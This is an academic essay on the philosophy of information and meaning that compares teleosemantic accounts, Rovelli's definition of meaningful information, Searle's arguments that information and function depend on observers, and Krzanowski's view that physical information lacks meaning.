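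Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp*, accepts Millikan's argument that Swampman can't serve as a specimen of a creature with representations. Millikan holds that the members of a scientific kind must resemble one another for a good reason, such as common descent, and Swampman resembles us only by coincidence. Richmond argues that Swampman still matters, and suggests using him the way scientists use experiments that remove something. If an animal performs a task just as well without a certain brain area, the area probably wasn't contributing. Likewise, we can imagine removing the history from a case that cognitive scientists explain by representations, and ask whether the explanation still works. This doesn't require assuming that Swampman belongs to a scientific kind, just as researchers who test frogs with cardboard cutouts don't assume that the cutouts are prey.

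A swamp frog's tongue would hit the fly, and we could explain how in the same way as for any frog, by a signal that correlates with the fly's position. But the explanation of why there are frogs with such a signal would fail. Shea thinks we would also lose the difference between success and failure. He imagines a swamp creature, Catcher, that reliably catches moving objects, and another, Misser, that just as reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand. If an outcome counts as a success just because it is reliable, a miss is a success for Misser. If an accident made Catcher behave like Misser, we would want to say that it was going wrong. Without a history, we could say only that it used to do one thing reliably and now does another.

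The argument is effective against theories that rely only on what a system reliably does. It is less effective against Rovelli, whose standard of success, staying alive, doesn't depend on the past. A swamp creature that reliably picks poisonous berries fails by that standard from its first meal. Shea replies to forward-looking theories that future benefits are not part of the cluster he finds in nature. In that cluster, past benefits explain why systems reliably produce their outcomes.

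Shea's theory is also more favorable to Swampman than Millikan's. Shea expects a swamp version of a simple system to acquire functions as soon as it starts learning from its surroundings or surviving because of what it does. He thinks a human Swampman might have real thoughts from the first moment, because he is conscious or more sophisticated than a simple system.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert make a practical version of the complaint in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They object that teleosemantics applies only to things that undergo natural selection, so it is unclear how to treat protocells, synthetic organisms and nonliving systems. The objection is fair to a theory that counts only natural selection, but few teleosemanticists are so strict. Millikan and Papineau include learning, Justin Garson includes any process that keeps some things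 and discards others, and Shea includes a single organism's survival. On Shea's view, a protocell could acquire functions within its own lifetime. He also accepts functions that come from a designer, which covers synthetic organisms, but a state with that kind of function gets its meaning from someone else's intentions.

An account of selection history can also be too permissive. If merely outlasting others counts as selection, then hard pebbles on a beach have been selected over soft ones. Shea avoids this result by referring to the survival of organisms, but he then relies on a distinction between organisms and other things, as Rovelli does.

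Other theories keep functions but drop most of the history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has a function if performing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Gualtiero Piccinini counts regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction as functions. Nanay's theory, like Rovelli's, implies that Swampman has meaningful states immediately, though critics doubt that its account of function is satisfactory.

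### Which account handles error better?

Rovelli's definition could count the mutant bacterium that swims away from food as wrong only if we add that a state means the condition under which acting on it succeeds. Millikan's account doesn't need this addition, because the mutant's ancestors survived by swimming left when food was on the left. State L therefore still means "food on the left" in the mutant, although this is usually false.

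The bar magnet is a similar case. The bacterium's compass is harmful if we calculate significance in the tank with the magnet in place, and useful if we calculate it in the pond. To say that the bacterium in the tank is *mistaken*, we have to judge its behaviour there by the standard of the pond. Selection history gives a reason to do so, because the compass was selected for its usefulness in the pond.

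Kolchinsky and Wolpert's search for the environment that suits a system best doesn't depend on the system's history, and it gave sensible results for the agent that flees its food. For the frog, though, the best environment might be one where every small, dark, moving thing contains every nutrient a frog needs. The frog's signal would then mean "perfect meal here", and it would be wrong whenever an ordinary fly triggered it. Limiting the search to environments that frogs have lived in would solve this, but it would make the search depend on history.

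Appealing to selection history has its own weaknesses. If northern magnetic bacteria drift south, their magnets will at first be in error, and selection will favour any bacteria whose magnets happen to point the other way. After a thousand generations the survivors' magnets presumably mean "oxygen-free water this way" because of their southern ancestors, but there is no obvious generation in which the old standard gave way to the new. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici, 2012) raises a different worry. It might turn out that nothing is really coloured and that our experience of colour misleads everyone in the same way all the time. Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's theories all have trouble allowing for this. On Millikan's account, for example, a beaver's splash can be false nine times in ten, but it could not have been false every time,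 because then diving in response would never have helped.

The historical answer implies that Swampman, a copy of Davidson with no selection history, has no thoughts, but most of us feel sure that he would. The corresponding implication for bacteria is easier to accept, because few of us have any firm conviction about whether the states of a bacterium that assembled itself this morning would mean anything.

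### How far down the tree of life

These theories differ widely on which organisms have meaningful states. Millikan's arguably attributes representations to every living thing. Shea's is somewhat narrower but still seems to include many plants, single-celled creatures with nuclei, and bacteria. Neander's theory applies to organisms with sensory systems. Dretske's 1986 version would exclude anything that cannot learn new ways of detecting the same thing. Papineau once doubted that creatures without beliefs and desires had states with definite contents, but later extended his theory to simpler creatures.

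Tyler Burge thinks the generous theories are mistaken, because we should attribute representations to a system only if doing so explains something we could not explain otherwise, and he thinks it does not in the case of a bacterium or a plant. In his view, representation begins with *perceptual constancies*, such as the ability to register an object's size as the same while its image on the retina shrinks. Peter Schulte has answered that a teleosemanticist can adopt this requirement. Patrick Butlin proposes a weaker one, that the consumer of a signal should have separate processes for producing behaviour and for fitting that behaviour to circumstances. Artiga defends the generous view and replies that Burge assumes what he needs to prove when he says such attributions explain nothing.

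Human thought is harder to explain in these terms, and nobody has yet explained how people think about democracy or quarks. Quarks have been everywhere throughout our history, so no ancestor gained an advantage by responding to their presence. Millikan answers that selection can shape a mechanism whose products are new. When an octopus matches a seabed that no octopus has seen before, the pattern on its skin has the function of hiding it there, because the mechanism that made the pattern has the function of matching whatever the octopus is on. Learning may give new thoughts their contents in the same way. If so, a person's thought about quarks gets its content from much older mechanisms, some of which may at first have only steered a cell towards food.

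## Searle's argument that information depends on a conscious mind

Accounts that trace meaning back to bacteria and frogs assume that a cell can carry information, or have parts with functions, even if nobody ever finds out. John Searle held instead that information exists only in conscious minds and in things that conscious minds interpret, and that functions, including the heart's, exist only because observers assign them.

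Searle came to this view by thinking about computers. His Chinese Room argument of 1980 imagines a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a program, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. At the time he still assumed that computers manipulate symbols, but he gave up that assumption in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990).

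### Symbols, gates and walls

His argument runs as follows:

1. To compute is to manipulate symbols according to rules.
2. The definition of a symbol does not mention any physical feature.
3. So something is a symbol only if someone assigns it that role.
4. So nobody could discover that a brain is a computer, though anyone could choose to describe it as one.

The definition of computing comes from Alan Turing, who imagined a machine that writes and erases 0s and 1s on a tape. A laptop contains no literal 0s or 1s. Engineers treat one voltage as 0 and another as 1, and they could have used cogs or water pipes instead. The philosopher Ned Block described computer parts that work using cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested a flock of trained pigeons. People who think of the mind as a program welcome such examples because they suggest that the program matters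 and the material does not. Searle thought the examples should worry them. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect.

*Cognitivism and Explanatory Relativity* (1998), a reply to Searle, repeats Block's example of an electrical gate whose function depends on which voltage counts as 1. The gate has two inputs and one output, each at either 4 or 7 volts, and the output is at 4 volts only when both inputs are. If engineers count 4 volts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If they count 7 volts as 1, the output is 1 whenever either input is, so the same device is an OR gate, and no measurement of the voltages could show which it really is.

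Searle also argued that if an object is a computer whenever someone can describe it in 0s and 1s, then everything is a computer, including the solar system and the state of Kansas. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs, so we would learn nothing about the brain by learning that it runs a program.

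The wall is a weak example, as Searle more or less conceded straight away. WordStar determines what would happen if the user pressed a different key, whereas a pattern picked out in a wall matches at most a single run of the program. He accepted that a better definition of computation would probably exclude the wall by requiring the right causal relations between a machine's states and that people can program and control it. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, reports a referee's similar suggestion that many objects have states someone could pair with the steps of a program, but an object runs the program only if a physical copy of it interacts in the right way with the rest of the device.

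Searle thought this concession did not help his opponents, because a stricter definition only reduces the number of things people could use as computers. He compared computers to chairs. Few rocks are shaped like chairs, and even those do not function as chairs until somebody treats them as chairs. Block's gate supports him, because its causal structure would satisfy even a strict definition, yet whether it is an AND gate or an OR gate depends on how people label the voltages.

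Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, defends this part of the argument but objects to the term "observer-relative". A laptop is a computer because its designers matched voltages to digits, so it does not become one when someone looks at it or stop being one when people forget what it is for. The designers' assignment is a historical fact, like a central bank's decision that certain pieces of paper are money, so whether something is a computer has an objective answer. But Preston agrees with Searle that computing is not an intrinsic property of the machine, and says that nothing in physics, chemistry or biology depends on a prior assignment of this kind.

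The genetic code may show that an arbitrary assignment does not need anyone to make it. White points out in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation* that each group of three bases in the coding parts of DNA stands for an amino acid, though nothing in the nature of the group requires it to stand for that one. Some scheme arose, perhaps by accident, and persisted because a standard scheme makes it easier for viable variants to arise. The pairing is as arbitrary as the choice of 4 volts for 1, but the cell's own machinery fixes it. A biologist who swapped two entries in the genetic code table would be mistaken, whereas an engineer who swapped the labels on Block's gate would only be describing it differently. If the groups of bases are symbols, step 3 of Searle's argument is false.

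### "Who is the user?"

An ordinary computer poses no problem for Searle, because its designers and users interpret what happens inside it. He asked who interprets what happens inside the brain. In David Marr's theory of vision, the visual system turns a flat pattern on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the scene. Searle asked who reads that description. If the reader is a little person in the head, a *homunculus*, the theory explains seeing by assuming someone inside who already understands what is in front of the eyes.

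Daniel Dennett had proposed to replace the clever homunculus with stupider and stupider ones. Searle illustrated the idea with a computer that multiplies six by eight. The homunculus at the top knows how to multiply, but the one below can only add, so he adds six to itself seven times. Those below him can only convert numbers into binary, and the ones at the bottom can only say "zero" or "one". A simple switch can do that, so no homunculus seems to be left. Searle replied that a switch merely flips, and that someone still has to count one of its positions as 0 and the other as 1.

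He added that if we say the brain computes, we could equally say that a nail computes how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood. *The Explanation of Cognition* (Searle, 1997) gives the similar example of a falling stone. The stone falls ½gt² in t seconds without calculating anything. But a person at the top of a cliff can drop the stone, time its fall and calculate the cliff's height, which is about 44 metres if the fall takes three seconds. The stone is then a simple computer, but only for the person using it to make the calculation.

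A bacterium does not need a homunculus to use its switch. State L sets off the movements that take the cell left, and the parts that move the cell do not have to read the state or treat it as a digit. Searle's objection works against theories in which the brain contains a text that something must understand, but not against theories in which an inner state matters because of what it causes. A nail also responds to its surroundings without reading anything, but it would last just as long if its depth had no connection with the force of the hammer, whereas many bacteria would starve if the switch had no connection with the food.

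### From computation to information

Searle's opponents could give up talk of symbols and say only that the brain processes information, as a fact of biology. Searle called this view one of the worst mistakes in cognitive science. When people use a computer, they encode information as voltages, the circuits change state, and people interpret the result. When a person sees a car coming, light strikes the retina and sets off a chain of electrochemical reactions that ends in a visual experience. A computer model of vision might print "There is a car coming toward me", and the person might say the same words. But the person's visual experience, unlike the printed sentence, needs no one to interpret it.

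In 1997 Searle distinguished three ways we talk about information. A person who knows the way to San Jose has information that does not depend on any observer. A book with directions to San Jose also contains information, but only because people can interpret the words. He thought that tree rings do not literally contain information about a tree's age, because wood does not express anything. A knowledgeable person can work out the age because the number of rings varies exactly with the number of years. He allowed that many people now use "information" for this covariance, and for what DNA contains. He called this usage "perfectly reasonable", but insisted that it is a different meaning of the word, in which information is not *about* anything.

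Searle therefore accepted the covariance that Rovelli's account starts from, which Rovelli calls relative information. Neither thinks that covariance amounts to meaning by itself. Searle's claim that all information depends on minds applies only to information with content. He and Rovelli disagree about whether some further physical condition can give content to a covariance.

Searle argued against explaining behaviour by information in the brain, using the example of his dog Ludwig, who was good at catching tennis balls. If the information exists only because scientists interpret Ludwig's brain that way, it cannot be what makes him jump. If something inside Ludwig interprets it, the explanation has brought back the homunculus. Searle noted that economists avoid this problem. They can say that a rise in interest rates caused a rise in the dollar, even though both exist only because of people's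 attitudes, because they include those people in what they study.

In *Consciousness and Language*, a review of Searle's 2002 book of the same name, Proust objects that Searle treats information as something a thinker has to read off. On that view, explaining thought in terms of information is bound to be circular, but the circularity disappears if information is covariance. Proust notes that for a brain state to represent something, Dretske also required it to trigger a regular response and to have the function of carrying information. Searle would accept that the covariance and the triggering are ordinary facts about the brain, but he argued that functions are not.

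### Is using a correlation like pumping or like computing?

Searle wanted to know whether brains are computers in the way hearts are pumps. He thought hearts "intrinsically pump blood", whatever people call it. He also thought that we classify thermostats, like carburettors, by their physical effects, but that a thermostat follows a rule only relative to the people who design and use it. So it matters whether a bacterium's use of a correlation is more like pumping or computing.

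We can test this by swapping the labels, as we did with Block's gate. Calling 7 volts "1" instead of "0" changes what the gate computes. But if a biologist swaps the names of states L and R, only her notes change. The bacterium still swims left in the same chemical state, its switch still matches the food nine times out of ten, and in Rovelli's calculation the correlation still saves twenty bacteria in a hundred. Neither the number of bits nor the value of M depends on the labels, so in this respect using a correlation is like pumping.

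Rovelli's account of signals does resemble computing in one way, since his condition that another carrier could easily take a signal's place sounds like the claim that a computer can be made of anything. But some thermostats use a metal strip that bends and others use an electronic sensor, and they are all thermostats because they have the same effect on the temperature. In the same way, different molecules could all signal sugar because they would all get the cell to its food.

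Searle's own example of a good explanation depends on covariance. He praised a 1959 study of the frog's eye for explaining how the eye works in terms of nerves, and he said that a program would add nothing. The passage he quotes describes a nerve fibre that does not respond when the general lighting changes but fires when a sharp edge moves into its field and stops there. This describes what the nerve's activity varies with, as well as the nerve itself. We could hardly understand why the fibre helps the frog from its anatomy alone.

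Searle could reply that "using a correlation" is not a term of physics, any more than "symbol" is. Whether this matters depends on what he means by "intrinsic". Endicott complains of an "exasperating proliferation of meanings" and distinguishes three:

- A property is intrinsic to physics if lower-level physical properties are enough to determine it.
- A property is intrinsic to physics if we can define it in physical terms.
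- A property is intrinsic if it is real, and does not exist merely "as if" or relative to an observer.

A heart's pumping is intrinsic in two senses: its physical structure and surroundings determine that it pumps, and it really does pump, even though physics does not define "pump". Searle argues that because we cannot define symbols in physical terms, they exist only in the eyes of observers. By the same reasoning, hearts would pump only in the eyes of observers, which he denied. Preston makes this point, adding that whether his heart pumps blood does not depend on what anyone thinks. The bacterium's use of a correlation is intrinsic in the same two senses, provided that we count its surroundings among the physical facts.

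We can also choose the terms in which we describe something without making the thing itself depend on us. In White's example of a melting ice cube, physicists choose to describe the ice by a few large-scale quantities instead of the position of every molecule, and its entropy depends on that choice. But White quotes Shalizi and Moore's remark that it would be absurd to think the ice melts because someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. Rovelli also chooses the variables he uses to describe a bacterium, but his choice does not affect whether it starves.

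Endicott concludes that people who think the brain really computes need not worry about Searle's arguments until Searle gives more support for the main premises. This may be too generous to them, since Block's gate does seem to need someone to say which voltage counts as 1. But Rovelli's account does not require the brain, or the bacterium, to compute anything.

### Does a heart have a function?

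Searle thought that hearts would pump blood whether or not there were observers, but that they have the *function* of pumping blood only because observers give it to them. *Screwdriver Philosophy* (Kroes, 2003) explains this theory of functions, which Searle presented in *The Construction of Social Reality*. In his view, when we say that something has a function, we place it in a system that we define partly by values or purposes. Biologists who say that the heart's function is to pump blood assume that survival is valuable and imply that the heart is *supposed* to pump. Their claim goes beyond cause and effect, because a defective heart that never pumps still has the function of pumping.

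Searle's theory has trouble even with tools. Kroes points out that a coin can turn a screw, so the physical ability to turn screws does not make something a screwdriver. If people's intentions settle the matter, Searle has to explain why the designer's intentions should count for more than those of someone who uses the coin that way, and he doesn't. Kroes concludes that Searle cannot distinguish a thing's proper function from an accidental one.

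The selection account of function distinguishes a heart's function from its other effects. A heart pumps blood and makes throbbing sounds, but *Function and Teleology* explains that, on this account, only the pumping is its function, because only the pumping explains why there are hearts today. This explanation does not mention anyone's values.

Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, quotes Searle as writing that "the heart does not have any functions" in addition to its causal relations. On this view, Dennett argues, an aeroplane's wings are really for flying but an eagle's are not. If one biologist said the eagle's wings were for flying and another said they were for displaying feathers, neither would be closer to the truth. This is a little unfair to Searle, who thought there are objective facts about observer-relative things, such as which pieces of paper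 are money. Once biologists take survival as their standard, it is a fact that eagles survive by flying.

But this defence of Searle also helps Rovelli. If functions become matters of fact once someone has specified a standard, then Rovelli can specify survival as the standard in his definition, and the rest is a question of cause and effect. Our values may explain why we are interested in M, but the bacterium's M is 0.20 whether or not we want it to survive.

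Searle has a better case on error. If a bacterium is in state L while the food is on the right, Rovelli wants to call the information in that state untrue. Searle thought that Darwin's achievement was to explain living things without goals. A fish has its shape because of its genes, and fish with that shape survive better than fish without it. Survival is then "just something that happens". One could say the same of the bacterium, which swims left because of its switch and may starve because the food is on the right. Nothing seems to have gone wrong unless someone wants the bacterium to live.

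Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* also starts from the defective heart. Searle infers from it that a function must involve a value as well as a cause, but Millikan infers that the relevant causes are in the past. She argues that definitions of function that leave out history cannot deal properly with things that are unable to perform their functions. Her definition is more like a theoretical one than an analysis of what people ordinarily mean by "function", so she does not have to show that it captures everything people mean by "supposed to".

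If "supposed to" expresses a demand, Searle is right that selection cannot supply it. But we can call a bacterium's state false without demanding anything of the bacterium, as long as the state has a condition, such as food on the left, that fails to hold. Either selection history or successful action can supply that condition. Human beliefs are harder to explain, because someone who finds out that a belief is false ought to give it up, and it is not obvious how a fact about ancestors could explain that "ought".

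### Food, sand and three kinds of relativity

In 2014 The New York Review of Books published a dispute between Searle and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford whose book *The 4th Revolution* Searle had reviewed harshly. Floridi accused Searle of dividing the world into the relative and the absolute, when many things are *relational*. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, but it is not a matter of opinion, because sand is never food. Floridi said that information such as a train timetable is relational too, since it depends on the right kind of message and the right kind of receiver. He wrote that insisting it be either relative or absolute is as naive as insisting that the border between two countries must be in one of them.

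Searle answered that information exists either in conscious thought or in derivative forms, such as books, computers and temperature gauges, and depends on conscious minds in both cases. He devoted much of his reply to Floridi's statement that "what is real is informational" and did not discuss the example of food. In a letter to the same magazine, McGinn (2014) sided with Searle and blamed much current talk of information on a confusion between its intrinsic and projected forms.

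Searle should have answered the example of grass, which is food for cows but not for cats. Being food depends on the eater, but not on what the eater thinks, because a cat that developed a taste for grass would still starve on it. Unless bacteria are conscious, sugar could have been food for them in a world without conscious agents. So by Searle's own test, being food is observer-independent, even though it is relative to an organism. Floridi was wrong to think that Searle's distinction cannot accommodate relational facts, but Searle did not explain why information could not be one of them.

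The timetable is a worse example, because printed times mean something only to people who share certain conventions. Van den Herik (2013), in *Is Information Out There?*, also calls information relational, but he requires an agent who knows how to interpret it. He therefore rejects Floridi's claim that Egyptian hieroglyphs had a meaning before the Rosetta Stone allowed scholars to read them. Yet he also says that without the stone their meaning would have been lost forever, and a text cannot lose a meaning it never had. It is more natural to say that the Egyptians gave the hieroglyphs their meaning, as Preston says that designers make something a computer, and that for a long time nobody knew what it was. The meaning of the hieroglyphs then depends on the minds of the people who wrote them.

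"Agent-relative" can mean that something depends on an observer's attitude, that it holds between a thing and a system the thing affects, or that it exists only in someone's experience. Two questions are enough to tell these apart:

| Sense of "agent-relative" | Example | Could it exist without any minds? | Does it depend on what observers think or decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude-dependent | a piece of paper's being money | no | yes |
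| Relational | sugar's being food for a bacterium | yes | no |
| Experiential | a pain | no | no |

Rovelli's meaningful information is relational. Whether a correlation is meaningful depends on the organism, since sugar on the left matters to a bacterium that eats sugar but not to one that lives on something else. This does not depend on anyone's attitude, because M would be the same if everybody were wrong about how the bacterium works. Meaningful information also does not have to exist in anyone's experience, because its definition refers only to correlations and chances of death.

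When scientists apply such a definition, choosing which organism to study doesn't make information depend on their attitudes. It only specifies the question, as when we say whether we are asking if grass is food for cows or for cats. The choice of which cases to count when calculating the probabilities is more troublesome, because if nothing in nature settled it, the size of M would depend partly on an observer's decision.

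Searle could accept that relational facts of this kind exist and still refuse to call them meaning. Dennett describes a problem with that refusal. Suppose neurophysiologists are tempted to say that one state of a spider's nervous system represents the location of a fly in its web, and another the best route to it. Searle thought that a system is either conscious or not, and admitted that he had no idea whether fleas, crabs or snails are conscious. The scientists therefore could not know whether the first state really represents the fly's location until they knew whether spiders are conscious, even if they knew exactly how that state guides the spider to its prey.

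Searle could recommend describing what a state varies with and what it does, without saying that it "represents" anything. But to show that using the word would be wrong, he needs a reason why only a conscious being can have states that are about something. His arguments about symbols, walls and homunculi do not give that reason, so he has to rely on a separate principle that ties every genuine intentional state to consciousness.

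## Krzanowski's view that physical information has no meaning

Krzanowski borrows Searle's vocabulary but ties meaning to consciousness less consistently than Searle does. In *Why can information not be defined as being purely epistemic?* (2020), he writes that "the seat of meaning is a conscious agent, not physical structures", and Searle would agree. Elsewhere he allows that the agent could be a plant, a cell or a machine, and if it could be a cell, his objection to Rovelli is hard to defend.

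### Concrete and abstract information

In *What Is Physical Information?*, Krzanowski (2020) sorts the many definitions of information into two groups. *Concrete information* is a physical phenomenon. It exists wherever there is physical reality, whether or not anyone perceives it, like the rocks on the dark side of the moon. *Abstract information* is what an agent makes of physical stimuli, and it exists only for that agent. The same concrete information can mean different things to different agents, and nothing to some. In other work he calls the two kinds ontological and epistemic information.

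Krzanowski gives concrete information three features: it exists objectively, it has no meaning, and it expresses the organisation of physical things or is responsible for it. He says we need all three to pick it out, because everything in the physical world exists objectively, lacks meaning and has some organisation. But then everything has all three features, and the list fits a rock as well as it fits the information in the rock. So the theory depends on what "responsible for" means.

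Krzanowski finds concrete information in everything physical, so he asks whether a view like his might be related to panpsychism, and leaves the question open. The second feature he attributes to this information, its lack of meaning, suggests that the two views are not related, because information without meaning is not much like a mind.

He illustrates the lack of meaning with a falling tree. The tree sends out a wave of air pressure, which is organised but means nothing in itself, and a person close enough to hear it adds the meaning. Rovelli could agree, since on his account too the correlation between the wave and the fall alone is not meaning. It is harder to say what a hearer must be like to add meaning. A squirrel might bolt at the same sound, and the example does not settle whether it adds meaning or only reacts.

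### The same music in air and vinyl

A piece of music can take the form of waves in the air or of grooves on a record. Krzanowski thinks these objects have nothing physical in common, yet people count them as the same piece. One might conclude that the music is a third, abstract thing that both objects carry. He rejects this. People shape the air and the vinyl according to an agreed standard and later decode them by the same standard, so the music is the same only because people interpret it as the same. It exists in the minds of composers and listeners, and a mind from another world might make something quite different of the groove. (A table in the same paper puts abstract information "somewhere outside of space and time", which is hard to reconcile with this.)

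The groove and the sound do have something physical in common. The bends in the groove match the rise and fall of air pressure at the performance, which is why a record player can turn one into the other in an empty room. Krzanowski mentions in a note that someone can copy a radio performance onto a cassette without losing the music. Listeners are needed to make the pattern music and not just sound, but what the groove and the sound share is a correlation. Krzanowski says that concrete information exists "whether there is any correlation or not", because each object has its own organisation. But the groove's organisation alone would not make it a recording of anything.

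The example also covers only things that people make for other people. Krzanowski extends it to books, symbols, computer programs, the rules of games and works of art, which all get their meaning from their makers and users, much as a banknote gets its value. But the bacterium's case involves no agreed standard, and the genetic code arose without any agreement. So the example gives good reason to think that the meaning of a recording depends on minds, which Rovelli never denied.

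### Did Rovelli stretch the word?

In his commentary on Rovelli, Krzanowski grants that Rovelli may have closed the gap between physical and meaningful information, but "at the cost of stretching the meaning of meaning itself". He argues that if we redefine "meaning", "purpose" and "intentionality" to cover a bacterium's chemistry, the words no longer denote what they are supposed to, and it is unclear what they denote instead. He warns of "the Sokal affair in reverse". In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal got a journal of cultural studies to publish a parody full of misused physics, and Krzanowski fears that scientists will misuse the vocabulary of philosophy. He also worries that talk of purpose in evolution will bring back the idea of a designer.

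Scientists often extend ordinary words harmlessly. When physicists say that gravity does work on a falling stone, nobody concludes that gravity makes an effort. An extended word misleads people when they carry over conclusions that hold only for the old sense. "Meaning" could mislead in this way, because Rovelli hopes his kind of meaning will eventually lead to ours. But he is careful about how much he claims, calling his definition "the crucial first link of the chain" and describing the kind of meaning it covers as very primitive. Language and understanding would come with later links, so it is no surprise that the bacterium lacks them.

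A stronger objection would be that no number of further links could reach human thought. Krzanowski says only that theories of the cosmos and Bach's fugues are light years away from a bacterium's reactions, which makes the chain long but does not break it. In *What Is Physical Information?* he even suggests we could place meaning on a spectrum, from purely physical information to information that is fully meaningful to a human. He thinks the boundary between concrete and abstract information may seem fluid because people extend "meaning" to very simple organisms, and that Rovelli exploited this. But if meaning comes in degrees, there should be cases between rocks and people, and a bacterium is a reasonable candidate for the low end.

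His later objection is milder. Krzanowski (2025), in *Information*, a review of modern theories, reprints much of the commentary but leaves out the passages about stretching and panpsychism. He now says that physical information has no meaning "if meaning is understood as in cognitive sciences". Rovelli could accept that, because he is defining something simpler.

### If it is not structure, what is it?

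Krzanowski holds that concrete information is responsible for the structure of things but is not itself that structure. One reason he gives is that nobody knows exactly what structure is. He also thinks that equating information with mathematical structure would commit him to a form of Platonism, and that the structures philosophers describe are passive, whereas the Latin *informare* means "to shape". *Ontological Information* (Krzanowski and Polak, 2022), a short conference paper, gives the example of a teacup, whose shape expresses information but is not itself information.

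Krzanowski compares information with energy, which shows itself in a system's capacity to do work but is not work. A physicist can calculate from a raised weight's energy how much work it could do, but Krzanowski offers no comparable quantity that would help predict, for example, the shape of a teacup. He thinks formulas like Shannon's are useful, but that they measure the forms in which information shows itself and not the information.

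*An Inquiry Concerning the Persistence of Physical Information* (Krzanowski, 2023) gives his most definite answer, using the example of a snowflake. A snowflake's form appears when water vapour freezes and disappears when the flake melts. If information were that form, it would disappear too, and he thinks a basic feature of the universe could not be so short-lived. He therefore identifies information with nature's "latent order", its potential to produce complex structures in the right conditions, which lasts as long as nature does. He likens it to Aristotle's notion of potency. He also says that nobody can observe it directly, although in 2020 he had listed observability among the properties that make information physical.

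The argument works only for someone who already believes that information is fundamental. Anyone else can say that the snowflake's information melted with it.

Latent order is also a poor source of meaning. An agent that derives meaning from its surroundings has to respond to differences between situations, but nature's potential to form structures is the same whether sugar is to the left or the right of a bacterium, and whether a page is blank or printed. In 2020 Krzanowski said that every physical object has its own organisation, which does differ from case to case. By 2023 he had made information permanent, but only by removing the differences that an agent could use.

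### His critics and his reviewer

Łukasz Mścisławski, of Wrocław University of Science and Technology, finds the theory intriguing but doubts that it is about anything physical. In *Is information ontological or physical, or is it perhaps something else?* (2022), he sets out two possibilities. If information is simply inherent in matter, there is little more to say about it, and we still don't know why matter takes the forms it does. If information is responsible for physical structures but differs from what physicists study, it is metaphysical. He prefers the second reading because information as Krzanowski describes it seems to have no physical character of its own.

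Mścisławski also lists things the theory leaves out. Krzanowski treats space and time as a fixed background for information, but in general relativity spacetime is itself part of physical reality. He does not connect information with quantum theory. It is also unclear whether a change in an object changes its information or the information determines how the object changes. In private correspondence, Krzanowski told Mścisławski of the idea that information is a potential for creating structures, which Mścisławski says needs more research. Krzanowski published the idea the following year in his paper on snowflakes.

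Alexander Dumov and Ekaterina Alekseeva are much harsher. In *Should we consider information as a physical concept?* (2023), they accuse Krzanowski of turning a concept into a thing. They contrast him with the physicist Rolf Landauer, who held that information always has a physical carrier, so the laws of physics limit how anyone can process it. For Krzanowski, they say, those laws are manifestations of the order he calls information. If so, there should be a physics of information, with its own laws and measurements, but he offers only open questions, such as whether the total amount of information is constant.

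They conclude that Krzanowski is really reviving *hylemorphism*, Aristotle's doctrine that things consist of matter and form, though he lists it as an open question whether his view implies any such doctrine. They also apply the philosopher Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson's test that a use of the word "information" should be useful and not arbitrary. They think Krzanowski's use fails on both counts, because metaphysicians already have plenty of terms for a hidden order in reality, and his sense of the word fits neither scientific nor everyday usage.

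Paweł Polak (2022), in *Beyond epistemic concepts of information*, gives a much more favourable review of Krzanowski's book of the same year, *Ontological Information: Information in the Physical World*. Polak admires its method, which resembles the way historians reconstruct the earliest Greek philosophers from fragments. Krzanowski draws eight intuitions from scattered remarks by scientists and eleven claims from the work of philosophers and others. He reduces these to three claims, that information has no meaning, that it is physical, and that it is responsible for the organisation of the physical world. He treats the three as hypotheses that may change as science does. According to Polak, Krzanowski also warns that the concept is metaphysical, so he had already conceded part of what Dumov and Alekseeva would say a year later.

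Polak works at the same university in Kraków as Krzanowski and wrote the teacup paper with him, so his praise is not independent. He does point out a weakness in the method, which is that scientists' remarks about information may not match how they use the concept. He recommends studying its use in explanations, but adds that this was hardly possible when he was writing because so few studies used the concept.

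These criticisms weaken Krzanowski's account of what information is, but they do not show that Rovelli is right. Krzanowski could give up latent order and still hold that no physical arrangement has meaning without an agent.

### Who counts as an agent?

In *What Is Physical Information?* Krzanowski describes a view, held by some people, that anything organic or artificial can count as an agent, in a sufficiently abstract sense, if it "senses and reacts" to concrete information. He says it is disputable which agents can create meaning. But a table in the same paper lists biological and artificially intelligent systems among cognitive agents without these qualifications, and Krzanowski and Polak state the broad definition as their own. In his paper on epistemic information, Krzanowski suggests that a cell, a plant, a virus or even a fragment of a DNA strand could receive information, depending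 on how broadly we understand cognition, though he adds that we should be careful about which things we credit with such abilities.

This breadth matters because Krzanowski defines meaning as something of value to an agent, and says that an agent may derive from concrete information "something that has some significance for the agent's existence". A bacterium senses sugar and swims towards it, and sugar is significant for its existence. By his own definitions, then, the bacterium is an agent and its surroundings mean something to it. This is close to Rovelli's conclusion, but Krzanowski's definitions lead to it without using bits or chances of death.

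Krzanowski's definition of an agent is in one way broader than Rovelli's. The thermostat that protects a pump from overheating could be an agent because it senses and reacts, whereas Rovelli limits meaning to living things. Krzanowski also gives an evolutionary reason to expect organisms to interpret their environment, since those that fail to perceive it adequately do not survive.

Krzanowski could reply that an agent *creates* meaning, and that Rovelli wrongly finds it in the correlation. The reply would be stronger if he said what the bacterium does to create meaning besides sensing and reacting. He says we understand the process only vaguely. Unless it includes a further step, he and Rovelli are describing the same events and disagreeing about which part of them to call "meaning".

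### Would a narrower definition help?

Krzanowski needs a definition of "cognitive agent" that excludes the bacterium, and it should not assume the meaning it is supposed to explain. One of his definitions fails the second requirement, since he describes an agent as primarily a system "that creates meaning for itself".

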